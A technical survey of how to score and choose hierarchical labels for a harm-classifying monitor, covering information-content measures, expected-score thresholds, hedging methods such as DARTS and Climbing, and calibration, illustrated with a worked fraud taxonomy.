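Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, make their score asymmetric through the choice of denominator. The score adds the shared part of two paths, subtracts the rest and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. It is then divided by the maximum possible score for either the true category or the label. With equal link weights on the example tree, dividing by the true category's maximum gives "Fraud" 0.67 and the false sibling 0.75. Dividing by the label's maximum gives 0.80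 and 0.75, which reverses the order. For a monitor, explicit weights for missing and false detail seem preferable, because a reader can see and dispute their relative size.

Lanus and colleagues also show why ordinary F1 isn't enough. They compare two imaginary models, a "cautious" one that tends to name a parent or grandparent of the true category and an "aggressive" one that tends to name a child, grandchild or sibling. The two have the same average F1 although they make opposite errors.

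### Three measures of specificity

We can measure a label's specificity by its depth, the share of leaves it covers or the share of past cases it covers. In the example tree, depth and leaf share give the same ranking. To make the rankings differ, the table uses a tree in which everything outside financial harm is a single leaf called "Malware", for a total of nine leaves. It also uses an invented record of 1,024 past cases.

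| Category | Depth | Leaves covered | Bits by leaves | Past cases | Bits by past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Malware | 1 | 1 | 3.17 | 512 | 1.00 |
| Financial harm | 1 | 8 | 0.17 | 512 | 1.00 |
| Fraud | 2 | 4 | 1.17 | 256 | 2.00 |
| Impersonation fraud | 3 | 2 | 2.17 | 64 | 4.00 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 4 | 1 | 3.17 | 62 | 4.05 |
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 4 | 1 | 3.17 | 2 | 9.00 |

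Depth is a poor measure of specificity in this tree. "Malware" and "Financial harm" are both at depth 1, although "Malware" is as specific as the taxonomy allows and "Financial harm" leaves eight possibilities open. Tree distance has the same problem as hF here, since "Harm" is only one step from a malware case.

Leaf counts give every leaf the same specificity, which suits a test where the monitor should get as far down the tree as it can. But they depend on how finely each branch is divided. If the taxonomy's owner splits "Malware" into eight kinds, the information content of "Financial harm" rises from 0.17 bits to 1.00, even though its meaning hasn't changed.

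Estimating the probabilities from past cases avoids this dependence. Resnik sees it as an advantage that these probabilities adapt a fixed taxonomy to different contexts. At a bank where nearly every flag concerns fraud, for example, the label "Fraud" would have almost no information content.

Estimating information content from past cases favours common categories when the true harm is new. In the record above, fake-executive requests make up 62 of the 64 impersonation cases, so that label has only 0.05 bits more than its parent. If the true case is a cloned-voice call, Lin's measure gives "Impersonation fraud" 0.615 and the false sibling 0.613. A monitor that forces the first cloned-voice calls into the familiar category therefore scores almost as well as one that stops at the true parent. With leaf counts, the parent scores 0.81 and the sibling 0.68. Leaf counts look like the safer choice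 for tests of novel harms, even though they depend on the taxonomy.

### Categories with no past cases

A category that has never occurred has a past frequency of zero, so its information content, $-\log_2 0$, is infinite. This makes some scores useless. Under Resnik's measure, a single exact match on such a category would outweigh every other result in a test. Under Lin's measure, the infinite term is in the denominator, so "Impersonation fraud" would score 0 for the first cloned-voice call, the same as "Harm".

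The usual fix is smoothing, which adds a small number to the count of every leaf before calculating the shares. Suppose the record of 1,024 cases contains no cloned-voice calls. Adding 1 to each of the nine leaves gives the new category 10.0 bits, adding 0.5 gives 11.0 bits, and adding 0.01 gives 16.6 bits. Smoothing makes the score finite, but the developer's choice of constant largely determines the score for correctly labeling a new harm. With a very large constant, the record has little effect and the result approaches the leaf-count value of 3.17 bits.

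Counting the taxonomy's own categories avoids the problem, because a leaf counts as one whether or not anyone has seen a case. Lan, Chen and Li (2016), in *Grouping miRNAs of similar functions via weighted information content of gene ontology*, use a version that counts all descendants:

$$IC(c)=-\log\frac{1+\text{number of descendants of }c}{\text{number of categories}}$$

They object that this gives all leaves the same value regardless of depth, so they multiply the value by a weight that depends on the path above the category and take the square root. In their example, two leaves that both start at 0.845 end up at 0.671 and 0.737. This adjustment may suit gene functions, but in a harm taxonomy it would bring back part of the problem with depth. "Malware" could score lower than a cloned-voice call just because nobody had subdivided its branch.

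Leaf counts still change when someone adds a category. Adding the cloned-voice call as a ninth leaf raises the value of every existing leaf from 3.00 to 3.17 bits, so developers should compare monitors on the same version of the taxonomy.

### Harms with several parents

A cloned-voice call is a type of fraud, but a taxonomy could also classify it by method, victim or actor. Suppose we add three categories directly below "Harm" in the original 16-leaf tree and make the cloned-voice call a direct child of each. The table compares the call with one other leaf under each new category. These three leaves are outside financial harm, so in the original tree each was eight steps from the call and shared 0 bits with it.

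| New parent | Leaves covered | Other leaf below it | Tree distance | Resnik, in bits | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning (method) | 2 | Faked recording of a politician | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Harm to older people (victim) | 4 | Neglect in a care home | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Organised crime (actor) | 8 | Drug smuggling | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

By shortest path, calling the case "Drug smuggling" is now no worse than calling it "Fake-executive payment request". Extra parents can shorten paths but never lengthen them, so path length understates serious errors in a taxonomy with many cross-links. Information content is more robust to these links because sharing a broad parent adds little to the similarity score. Resnik gives a similar example in which "metal" and "chemical element" are equally close ancestors of nickel and gold but may differ in information content.

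Depth is now ambiguous as well, because the call is four steps below the root through "Fraud" and two through "Voice cloning". Lan and colleagues use the longest path. The call's leaf share is still 1 in 16, as long as the program counts each leaf once per category. For past cases, Resnik (2011), in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, treats membership of each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so a case counts in full towards every parent. Dividing it among the parents would make each of them look rarer, and so more specific, than it is.

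Measures that use the lowest common ancestor also need a rule for which ancestors to use when there are several. In an example from Kosmopoulos and colleagues, removing a redundant common ancestor lowers the F1 from 0.6 to 0.5, although the labels don't change. Two programs with different rules can therefore give the same monitor different scores.

No formula can determine which parent matters most. Lanus and colleagues point out that in DNA work, mistaking a house cat for a dog may be worse than mistaking it for a jaguar, while the reverse probably holds for a trail camera used in animal control. Similarly, a fraud investigator and a team that restricts voice-cloning tools need different information about the same call. Keeping separate trees for method, victim and actor, and scoring the label in each, would probably be better. A monitor could then be specific about the method without guessing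 at the actor, although annotators would have to record all three.

### Long descriptions that rule nothing out

Suppose a monitor describes the case as "deceptive, abusive or otherwise dangerous activity that could cause financial, physical or social damage to people or organisations". This description is longer than "Harm" but rules out none of the 16 leaves of the original tree. If a program converts it into a list of those leaves, the score depends on how the scoring rule handles lists.

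Scoring the list by its best match gives it a perfect score because it includes the true leaf. Resnik's measure for words uses a best-match rule, and he found that tobacco scored as closer to "horse" than to alcohol because "horse" is also slang for heroin. Under such a rule, a long description has more chances to match.

Rada and colleagues instead average the distances over all pairs. The list of 16 leaves then has an average distance of 6.1 from the true leaf, while "Harm" has a distance of 4, even though neither rules out any possibility. Under hF, the list scores 0.28 and "Harm" scores 0.33 if the root counts. If the root doesn't count, they score 0.24 and 0. Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a hierarchy with five leaves, where naming every leaf still earned an hF of 0.44.

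A more consistent approach is to combine the leaves that the whole description leaves open and calculate information content once. For a description $S$ that names several categories in a tree of $N$ leaves,

$$IC(S)=-\log_2\frac{\left|\bigcup_{c\in S}L(c)\right|}{N}$$

The long description and "Harm" both get 0 bits. Naming the two kinds of impersonation fraud gives 3 bits, the same as naming their parent. Scoring by shares of past cases gives these results, but scoring by depth can't, because every leaf in the list is at depth 4. The one exception is that a description covering every harm in the record gets 0 bits from shares of past cases even if it correctly rules out a category that nobody has seen yet.

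## Which label earns the most when the monitor is unsure

A monitor has to choose a label using only probabilities, such as 0.40 for a cloned-voice call and 0.30 for a fake-executive request. The best choice is the label with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Each scoring rule therefore implies a policy on hedging, which means giving a broader label because the narrower one is uncertain. A developer who picks a scoring rule also picks that policy, often without noticing.

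If $s(\hat c,\ell)$ is the score of label $\hat c$ when the true leaf is $\ell$, the expected score is

$$E[s(\hat c)]=\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,s(\hat c,\ell)$$

The best label is the one with the highest expected score, or the lowest expected distance if the metric is a distance. For example, "Impersonation fraud" is 1 step from the truth with probability 0.70, 3 steps with probability 0.15, 5 steps with probability 0.10 and 7 steps with probability 0.05, so its expected tree distance is 2.0.

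The table gives the expected result for each label on the path to the cloned-voice call. The figures are again worked examples, and the hierarchical scores count the root. "Fake-executive payment request" does slightly worse than the cloned-voice call in every row because it is equally deep but less probable.

| Score | Harm | Financial harm | Fraud | Impersonation fraud | Cloned-voice call | Best label |
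|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Cloned-voice call |
| hR | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Cloned-voice call |
| F1 from the lowest common ancestor | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 | Cloned-voice call |
| hF | 0.333 | 0.557 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.780 | Cloned-voice call |
| hF with β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | Impersonation fraud |
| Tree distance (lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Impersonation fraud |
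| hP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 | Harm |

Exact match and hR reward guessing a leaf, and hP rewards the empty label, as their definitions suggest. More surprisingly, the F1 from the lowest common ancestor also rewards guessing a leaf. It drops from 1 to 0.67 with the first step away from the truth and by less with each later step, so the chance of an exact match makes the guess worthwhile. Comparing finished labels doesn't reveal this, because "Fraud" and the false sibling get the same score, which makes the metric look neutral between vague and false labels.

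Under hF, the leaf scores only 0.002 higher than its parent. The two labels differ much more for a person reading them, because the leaf is false 60% of the time and the parent 30%.

### The majority rule for tree distance

Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) proved in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification* that, for tree distance, the best label is the deepest category with a probability above one half, so there is no need to calculate a whole row of the table. In the example, that label is "Impersonation fraud", which has a probability of 0.70, because the cloned-voice call has only 0.40.

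The proof compares a category $c$ with its parent. If the true leaf lies below $c$ (or is $c$), then $c$ is one step closer to it than the parent is. Otherwise $c$ is one step further away. The difference in expected distance is therefore

$$E[D(c)]-E[D(\text{parent of }c)]=(1-P(c))-P(c)=1-2P(c)$$

Moving down to $c$ from its parent shortens the expected distance exactly when $P(c)$ is above one half. Two siblings can't both be above one half, so the categories above that threshold form a single path from the root. No step off the path or past its end shortens the distance, because every category there has a probability of one half or less. The last category on the path is therefore the best label. A category at exactly one half ties with its parent.

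The result doesn't depend on how long the links are, a fact that Ramaswamy and colleagues call surprising. If a link is three times as long, a correct step down gains three times as much and a wrong one loses three times as much, so the break-even point stays at one half. A developer might lengthen the links near the root to penalize a monitor more heavily for confusing fraud with violence. This would change the scores, but not the label that a well-informed monitor should give. Jiang and Conrath's distance, which measures each link in bits, leads to the same label as counting steps, as long as every link has a length greater than zero.

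The best label can be a category even when none of its members is likely. In an illustration by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the rule picks a category with a total probability of 0.6, although no outcome in the tree has a probability above 0.2.

They also tested the rule on a collection of patents. A program that estimated each category's probability and then applied the rule gave answers that averaged 2.05 steps from the truth, compared with 2.29 for a standard classifier that ignored the hierarchy and 2.97 for always answering with the root. The program and the classifier also differed in training, so hedging may not explain the whole improvement. The test is still closer to harm labelling than most of the evidence, since the inputs were text.

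### Asking for more than an even chance

A label that is only slightly more likely to be true than false may be too risky for a monitor. Cao, Feng and An (2024), in *Consistent Hierarchical Classification with A Generalized Metric*, make the requirement adjustable by adding the charge $k$ for each level of the label's depth. A step down now costs an extra $k$ whether it is right or wrong, so the difference becomes $1-2P(c)+k$ and the best label is the deepest category with

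$$P(c)>\frac{1+k}{2}$$

The threshold is $(1+k)/2$, where $k$ is the penalty for depth (the paper calls it $c$). The threshold rises with $k$, so penalising depth makes a monitor choose vaguer labels. With $k=0.5$ the threshold is 0.75 and the best label in the example is "Fraud". With $k=0.8$ the best label is "Financial harm", and above $k=0.9$ only "Harm" is left.

The asymmetric loss, with its weights $u$ for missing and $v$ for false categories, has the same effect. A step down saves $u$ with probability $P(c)$ and otherwise costs $v$, so it pays when

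$$P(c)>\frac{v}{u+v}$$

At $v=2u$ the threshold is 0.67, and "Impersonation fraud" just passes. At $v=3u$ it is 0.75, and the best label is "Fraud". Mekala and Gupta derive this threshold separately for each link. They assume that the relative penalty for false detail increases further down, so the monitor has to be surer at each successive level.

Cao and colleagues measured the trade-off between specificity and accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object in 20 groups. With their best training method, raising $k$ from 0 to 0.8 reduced the average depth of the labels from 1.79 to 1.39, where 2 is a leaf, the most specific label, and reduced the share of false labels from 16.8% to 6.1%.

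Vague labels could still be false. At the same setting of 0.8, an older training method produced labels with an average depth of only 0.68, and 23.8% of them were false. Cao and colleagues attribute this to a loss function that is hard to optimise, which left the model poorly fitted.

### Why hF favours narrower labels

The threshold for hF is harder to see because it changes from case to case. A short calculation from the definition gives it for trees like the example, where all leaves are at the same depth. Let $t$ be the number of categories in the label's path, $n$ the number in the true path, and $S$ the sum of the probabilities of the categories in the label's path. Each of these categories applies to the case with its own probability, so the expected number of shared categories is $S$ and

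$$E[hF]=\frac{2S}{t+n}$$

Adding a child with probability $q$ changes this to $2(S+q)/(t+n+1)$, which is higher exactly when

$$q>\frac{S}{t+n}=\frac{E[hF]}{2}$$

A narrower label therefore raises the expected hF if its probability is more than half the current label's expected hF. For "Impersonation fraud", that threshold is half of 0.778, or 0.389, and the cloned-voice call's probability of 0.40 is just above it. Since hF can't be higher than 1, the threshold is never above one half. On such a tree, the label that hF favours is never shallower than the one tree distance favours, and it can be more likely false than true.

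*Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (Plaud et al.) shows that the usual cut-off of 0.5 is not optimal for hF. In its counterexample, a category has a probability of 0.75 and its most likely child has 0.35, so the cut-off selects only the parent. When the root doesn't count, selecting the parent gives an expected hF of 0.50, while naming the child gives 0.55.

No other fixed cut-off works either. In a second example, the parent has 0.90, one child has 0.55 and another has 0.35, as before. Naming only the first child gives an hF of 0.725, and adding the second lowers it to 0.720. Adding a child raises hF only if the child's probability is more than half the hF without it. For the 0.35 child, that threshold is 0.25 in the first example and 0.3625 in the second.

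The threshold for a given β is $E[hF_\beta]/(1+\beta^2)$, and lowering β raises it. On the example tree, "Impersonation fraud" is the best label for any β between about 0.45 and 0.97, just below the default of 1. Leaving out the root instead favors the leaf, whose lead grows from 0.002 to 0.011.

The number of levels above "Harm" can also change which label has the highest expected hF. With five more levels, the expected hF is 0.895 for "Impersonation fraud" and 0.890 for the cloned-voice call, so the best label changes even though the monitor's probabilities and the categories below "Harm" stay the same. Under tree distance, the extra levels don't affect the choice.

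### Finding the best label for other scores

Many scores have no simple threshold rule. A program can always calculate the expected score of every category, but this is slow when the taxonomy has thousands. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud and colleagues give a faster way to find the category with the highest expected score, for scores they call hierarchically reasonable. A score qualifies if every step down towards the true leaf improves it and every step down away from that leaf makes it worse. This is essentially the requirement that Kiritchenko and colleagues set for hF. Neither hP nor hR meets it.

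For a reasonable score, each category has two thresholds that a program can calculate in advance. If the category's probability is below the lower one, the category can't be the best label. If it is above the upper one, its parent can't be. The search has three steps:

1. Add up the leaf probabilities to get the probability of every category.
2. Use the thresholds to discard categories.
3. Calculate the expected score of each remaining category and take the best.

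For tree distance, both thresholds are one half and the third step is hardly needed. For other scores, the number of remaining candidates grows with the depth of the tree rather than its size. The search was about 60 times faster on average than checking every category. A slightly relaxed version of the definition covers Wu-Palmer similarity measured in links, which gives every label on the wrong side of the root a score of zero.

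hF also allows a monitor to name several categories at once, which makes the number of possible answers astronomical. Here Plaud and colleagues prove that a category can't be part of the best answer if

$$P(c)<\frac{1}{1+\beta^2(d+1)}$$

where $d$ is the depth of the deepest leaf below $c$, or of $c$ itself if it is a leaf. On the example tree, the limit is 0.17 at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is 0.44, which rules out the cloned-voice call without any further calculation. At β = 2 it is only 0.05, and the best answer is then to list both kinds of impersonation fraud, with an expected score of 0.81 against 0.78 for the cloned-voice call alone.

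Plaud and colleagues tested their method on two image collections, one of 608 everyday categories and one of 1,010 species. Using probabilities from already trained networks, they compared the best label under each score with the labels from common shortcuts, such as always using the most probable leaf. The improvement over the average shortcut was mostly between 1% and 5%, and about 10% for tree distance. It was small because the networks were confident about most images, and every sensible method gives the same leaf when a network is nearly certain of it.

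The difference is larger in uncertain cases. As the researchers blurred the images more, the advantage grew steadily for hF and tree distance, but for Wu-Palmer similarity and Lin's measure it first shrank and then grew. In one example, as they blurred a photograph of a golden retriever, the best label under hF changed from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog", and the majority rule eventually gave "carnivore". The most probable leaf was specific but wrong at the two strongest levels of blur. A new kind of harm may resemble a blurred image, because the evidence fits several categories but none of them well. Nobody has run the equivalent test on harm labels.

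### Choosing a score by its threshold

These results suggest choosing the threshold first and the score second. A developer can decide how probable a narrower category must be before the monitor names it by comparing the time lost to each kind of error. Suppose each missing level adds 5 minutes of reading for an investigator and each false level leads to 20 minutes of work in the wrong direction. Then $v=4u$ and the threshold is 0.80. Setting $k=0.6$ gives the same threshold. In the example, the best label would be "Fraud", which has a probability of 0.85.

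For a monitor whose labels go to people, a weighted tree distance of this kind seems a better choice than hF. Its threshold is explicit and doesn't change when someone adds levels at the top of the taxonomy. With β = 1, hF never requires more than 50% confidence, which is low for a label that may send an investigator looking for the wrong victim. hF is still useful for comparison with published results, and a lower β makes it more cautious, but the confidence it requires still varies from case to case.

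A weakness of a single threshold is that it treats every level alike. If a company routes cases by the level that includes "Impersonation fraud", a mistake at that level matters more than one below it. To account for this, the developer has to change the ratio of $v$ to $u$ at that level. Longer links won't help, because length doesn't affect the choice.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All these rules use the monitor's probabilities as given, so they work as intended only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that categories it gives a probability of 0.70 turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Plaud and colleagues assume correct probabilities in their proofs and leave estimating them to future work.

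Overconfidence makes labels too specific. Suppose the probabilities in the example are correct, but the monitor reports 0.60 for the cloned-voice call, 0.25 for the fake-executive request, and 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 for the rest. The majority rule now picks the leaf. Under the reported probabilities, that label would be 1.3 steps from the truth on average, but the true average is 2.2 steps, and the label is false 60% of the time instead of 30%. A higher threshold would help only if it exceeded the inflated 0.60.

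Cao and colleagues suspect a milder form of this problem in their own comparison. When they applied the rule to an ordinary classifier trained without the hierarchy, its labels at $k=0.8$ were slightly deeper than their own method's (1.43 against 1.39) and more often false (7.4% against 6.1%). They suggest that biased probability estimates caused this.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect. With ConvNeXt, one of the stronger networks Plaud and colleagues tested, the majority rule gave an average tree distance of 0.83, while naming the most probable leaf gave 0.81 (shorter is better). If the network's probabilities were correct, the rule could do worse only by chance. Underconfidence could explain the result, because it would make the rule choose a broad label too often, but the paper doesn't test this. With AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, the rule did clearly better than naming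 the most probable leaf, with a distance of 2.12 compared with 2.54.

Some classifiers estimate the probability of each category given its parent and multiply these probabilities along the path. Plaud and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that errors at high levels can then amplify errors lower down. If the monitor put "Financial harm" at 0.55 instead of 0.95 and got every later step right, "Fraud" would fall from 0.85 to 0.49. The majority rule would then stop at "Financial harm", two levels too early.

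A monitor that divides all its probability among the known leaves has none left for a kind of impersonation fraud that nobody has listed. Plaud and colleagues point out that a developer can add a "stopping" child below any category for cases that belong in that category but fit none of its other children. Suppose the monitor gave such a child under "Impersonation fraud" a probability of 0.25, leaving 0.27 for the cloned-voice call and 0.18 for the fake-executive request. "Impersonation fraud" would still total 0.70 and would be the best label under hF as well as tree distance.

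## Hedging classifiers and the price of an error

A developer can set a limit on false labels and look for the most specific labels that stay within it, instead of choosing a score first. Deng, Krause and colleagues proposed this for image recognition in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012). Their classifier could label a photograph "mammal" when its confidence was high enough for that label but too low for any particular mammal. Nearly all the experiments in this line of work use photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about harm labels. The calculations on the tree of harms are again worked examples.

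### Rewarding true information

Deng and colleagues reward a true label $v$ with its information content $r_v$, which depends on the share of the tree's leaves under $v$, and give no reward for a false label. On the example tree, the reward for a true label is 0 bits for "Harm", 1 for "Financial harm", 2 for "Fraud", 3 for "Impersonation fraud" and 4 for a leaf. They maximise the average reward $R$ while keeping the accuracy $\Phi$, the share of labels that are true, at or above a target $1-\varepsilon$. A solution always exists because labelling every case "Harm" gives perfect accuracy.

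Unlike hF, this reward gives no partial credit. For a cloned-voice call, "Fraud" earns 2 bits and the false sibling "Fake-executive payment request" earns 0, an order that suits a human investigator. But a label from the wrong half of the tree also earns 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete mistake.

To enforce the accuracy target, Deng and colleagues add a bonus $\lambda$ for every true label and choose the category with the highest value of $(r_v+\lambda)P(v)$. This can be rewritten as

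$$(r_v+\lambda)P(v)=\big[r_vP(v)-\lambda(1-P(v))\big]+\lambda$$

The final $\lambda$ is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining terms reward a true label by $r_v$ and penalize a false one by $\lambda$ bits. The table gives the part in square brackets for the example belief.

| Label | Probability true | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
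| Financial harm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | **0.45** | −0.05 |
| Fraud | 0.85 | 1.70 | **1.10** | 0.20 | −1.30 |
| Impersonation fraud | 0.70 | **2.10** | 0.90 | −0.90 | −3.90 |
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 0.40 | 1.60 | −0.80 | −4.40 | −10.40 |

"Impersonation fraud" scores highest, at 2.1 bits, when there is no penalty for errors ($\lambda = 0$). Even without a penalty, the monitor doesn't guess the leaf, because a false label forfeits the bits a safer one would have earned. "Fraud" scores highest once $\lambda$ rises above about 2.67, "Financial harm" above 7.5 and "Harm" above 19.

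A label worth $r$ bits has a higher expected score than "Harm" only if its probability of being correct is above $\lambda/(r+\lambda)$. Tests that let a model decline to answer use the same kind of rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests question-answering products, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only above 80% confidence. In a taxonomy, answering with the root, "Harm", amounts to declining, and categories between the root and the most specific labels are partial answers.

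Raising the price of an error never makes the chosen label less probable or more specific. However, Valmadre (2022) points out in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* that it doesn't necessarily move the label towards the root. Suppose a monitor gives the cloned-voice call a probability of 0.45 and splits the other 0.55 equally between two kinds of stalking that share the parent label "Stalking". At a price of zero, the cloned-voice call scores 1.80 bits and "Stalking" scores 1.65. Above a price of 1.5, "Stalking" scores higher, so a change meant to make the monitor more cautious has replaced one specific accusation with a different one.

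### How DARTS finds the price

Deng and colleagues call their algorithm DARTS, for Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search. It finds the price that produces the required accuracy:

1. Obtain a probability for every leaf from an ordinary classifier.
2. Add up the leaf probabilities to get the probability of every category.
3. Label each case with the category that has the highest $r_vP(v)$, which is the best label at $\lambda=0$.
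4. If these labels already meet the accuracy target, stop.
5. Otherwise, calculate an upper limit for the price, $\bar\lambda=(r_{max}(1-\varepsilon)-r_{root})/\varepsilon$, where $r_{max}$ is the reward for the most specific label.
6. Search between zero and this limit. Try the middle value, relabel the cases, measure the accuracy and keep the half of the range that contains the target. Repeat until the accuracy is at the target or just above it.

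For the example tree and a target of 90%, the upper limit on $\lambda$ is 4 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 36 bits. This is high enough because the chosen labels must score at least as well as labeling everything "Harm", so $(r_{max}+\lambda)\Phi\ge\lambda$. At $\lambda=36$, accuracy is at least 36/40, or 90%, if the probabilities are correct. The search only changes how the program turns probabilities into labels, so the classifier needs no retraining.

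If some price gives exactly the target accuracy, the resulting labels are the most informative ones possible. Call this labelling $f$ and let $g$ be any other labelling that meets the target. Since $f$ maximises $R+\lambda\Phi$,

$$R(g)\le R(f)+\lambda\,(\Phi(f)-\Phi(g))\le R(f)$$

The last step holds because $g$ is at least as accurate as $f$.

There may be no price that gives exactly the target accuracy. If every case produced the example belief, raising the price would make accuracy jump from 70% to 85%, then to 95% and 100%. To reach a target of 90%, DARTS would have to label every case "Financial harm", which gives an average of 0.95 bits of information. Labelling half the cases "Fraud" and half "Financial harm" would also reach 90%, and would give more information, at an average of 1.33 bits.

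Deng and colleagues prove that these jumps can't happen if the leaf probabilities vary continuously across all cases where the classifier isn't completely certain. Image classifiers usually come close to meeting this condition. A language model that states its confidence in round numbers might not, because many cases would then switch labels at the same price.

### Results on photographs

The experiments used linear classifiers on hand-designed image features, and these classifiers were far less accurate than modern networks. The smallest test had 65 classes, made up of 57 leaves and 8 broader categories. A flat classifier, which always names a leaf, was right 39.1% of the time. With no effective accuracy target, DARTS was right 58.3% of the time, and its correct answers gave slightly more information in total (0.412 of the maximum, compared with 0.391). Most of the benefit therefore came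 from avoiding false labels.

At 90% accuracy, 27% of the labels were leaves and 49% named one of five basic categories, such as "dog" or "cat". On average, the labels gave about 2 bits of correct information out of a possible 5.8.

The results on larger hierarchies were similar. With 1,000 leaves and no effective accuracy target, DARTS was 70.5% accurate, compared with 41.5% for the flat classifier, and again gave slightly more information. At 90% accuracy, 28% of its answers were leaves, 55% were intermediate categories and 17% were the root, "entity". With 7,404 leaves, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%.

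DARTS also did better than simpler rules, including one that names the most specific category whose probability meets a fixed threshold. That rule doesn't account for how much information is gained per extra error. With a threshold of 0.80, it names a parent category at 0.80 instead of its child at 0.79, although naming the child would add one bit of information for one more error per hundred cases.

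Deng and colleagues ran a test that resembles a monitor's first encounter with a new harm. They removed five classes from both the training images and the hierarchy: three dog breeds, ambulances and race cars. The flat classifier could only mislabel these images, because every label it could give was a different leaf. DARTS chose a correct broader category "a significant amount of the time". However, the accuracy target covered only the classes seen in training, so accuracy on the new ones was not guaranteed. The removed classes also had close relatives in the training set, which a new kind of harm may lack.

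Iqbal and Gall, in *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy-Specificity Trade-offs*, instead trained a small network to choose the level of the hierarchy. They object that DARTS can't produce fully specific labels and levels off at about 0.4 of the maximum information on the 57-leaf test. DARTS does hedge even when the penalty for an error is zero. But Iqbal and Gall's formula counts the specificity of false labels too, while Deng and colleagues count only true ones, and 0.4 is close to the 0.412 in Deng and colleagues' paper. The comparison may therefore mix two quantities. Naming a leaf every time would also have made the original classifier less accurate and less informative. With a modern network, Iqbal and Gall reached full specificity at about 90% accuracy, so hedging had much less left to improve.

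### Curves instead of single results

Each price or threshold gives only one combination of accuracy and specificity, so Valmadre argues for comparing classifiers across all thresholds and gives an efficient way to plot the full curve of accuracy against specificity. He tested several training methods on photographs of 10,000 species.

With a threshold of one half, Deep RTC had the highest F1 of all the methods, 72 out of 100, compared with 64 for an ordinary flat classifier. When Valmadre instead required 95% of the labels to be true, Deep RTC recovered only 18% of the information in the true labels, the lowest of any method, while the flat classifier recovered 46%. A developer who tested monitors only at the lower threshold could choose one that performs poorly when errors must be rare.

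Classifiers that work down the tree, estimating the probability of each category given its parent, did worse than the flat classifier at nearly every threshold. Valmadre suggests broad categories are so varied that it's easier to learn their members separately. In support of this, a network trained to name species got the third level of the taxonomy right 87.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for one trained on that level directly. If this carries over to harms, specific training labels would be valuable even for a monitor that often outputs broad labels.

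The ranking changed somewhat when he removed half the species from training. The flat classifier's average precision was 69 on the remaining species, against 63 for one of the top-down methods, but that top-down method was slightly ahead on the removed species, at 52 against 50. Results on known harms may therefore be a poor guide to which monitor will describe new harms best.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, use a simpler rule than DARTS, called Climbing. It starts at the most probable leaf and moves up until a category's probability reaches a threshold. In their motivating example, a model gives three subtypes of malignant brain tumour a probability of 0.33 each. A system that can only name a subtype or decline would decline, but Climbing reports a malignant tumour with 99% confidence.

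Since Climbing never leaves the path above the first leaf, raising the threshold can't turn a true label into a false one. Staying on that path can also waste information. In the stalking example, a threshold of one half would move Climbing from the cloned-voice call up to "Harm", although "Stalking" has a probability of 0.55. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) allows an answer to include several categories. Naming both "Cloned-voice emergency call" and "Stalking" would narrow the answer to 3 of the 16 leaves and, if the probabilities were correct, would always be true.

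To set the threshold, Goren and colleagues take a sample of labelled cases and find, for each case, the lowest threshold that would give it a true label. They sort these values from lowest to highest and, for a 90% target, pick the one about nine tenths of the way up. The table compares their method's average results with those of DARTS on 1,115 image classifiers. Coverage is the specificity of the labels as a share of the maximum, whether or not the labels are true.

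| Accuracy target | Coverage with DARTS | Coverage with the threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The threshold method also came closer to its targets, missing by an average of 0.02 percentage points for targets of 90% and above, while DARTS missed by 0.40 to 0.73. For one network and a 95% target, DARTS labelled everything with the root. But the threshold method's guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. A novel harm breaks that assumption, so the promised accuracy may not hold for the cases where hedging matters most.

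Researchers have begun to apply the approach beyond photographs of objects. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies it to long generated texts, where a model replaces uncertain details with more general statements. *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets* (2026) uses a rule equivalent to Climbing to decide how much of a prediction about surgery to display, while leaving the full prediction unchanged.

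### Errors that cancel out

All these methods depend on the probabilities at several levels of the tree, and an overall check can miss errors in them. Suppose a monitor gives "Impersonation fraud" a probability of 0.70 and "Fraud" 0.85, as in the example belief, but such cases are actually impersonation fraud 70% of the time and fraud of any kind only 75% of the time. A check on the label "Impersonation fraud" finds no error because the monitor overestimates the chance that the case is fraud and underestimates the chance that a fraud involves impersonation, and the two errors cancel. If the developer then raises the price of an error and the monitor falls back to "Fraud", that label is false 25% of the time instead of the expected 15%.

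Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, prove that the gap between the expected and the actual score is a sum of contributions from the tree's branching points. In this example, the branching below "Financial harm" contributes −0.08 and the one below "Fraud" contributes +0.08. Their method checks each contribution separately and corrects the probabilities only where the error is too large.

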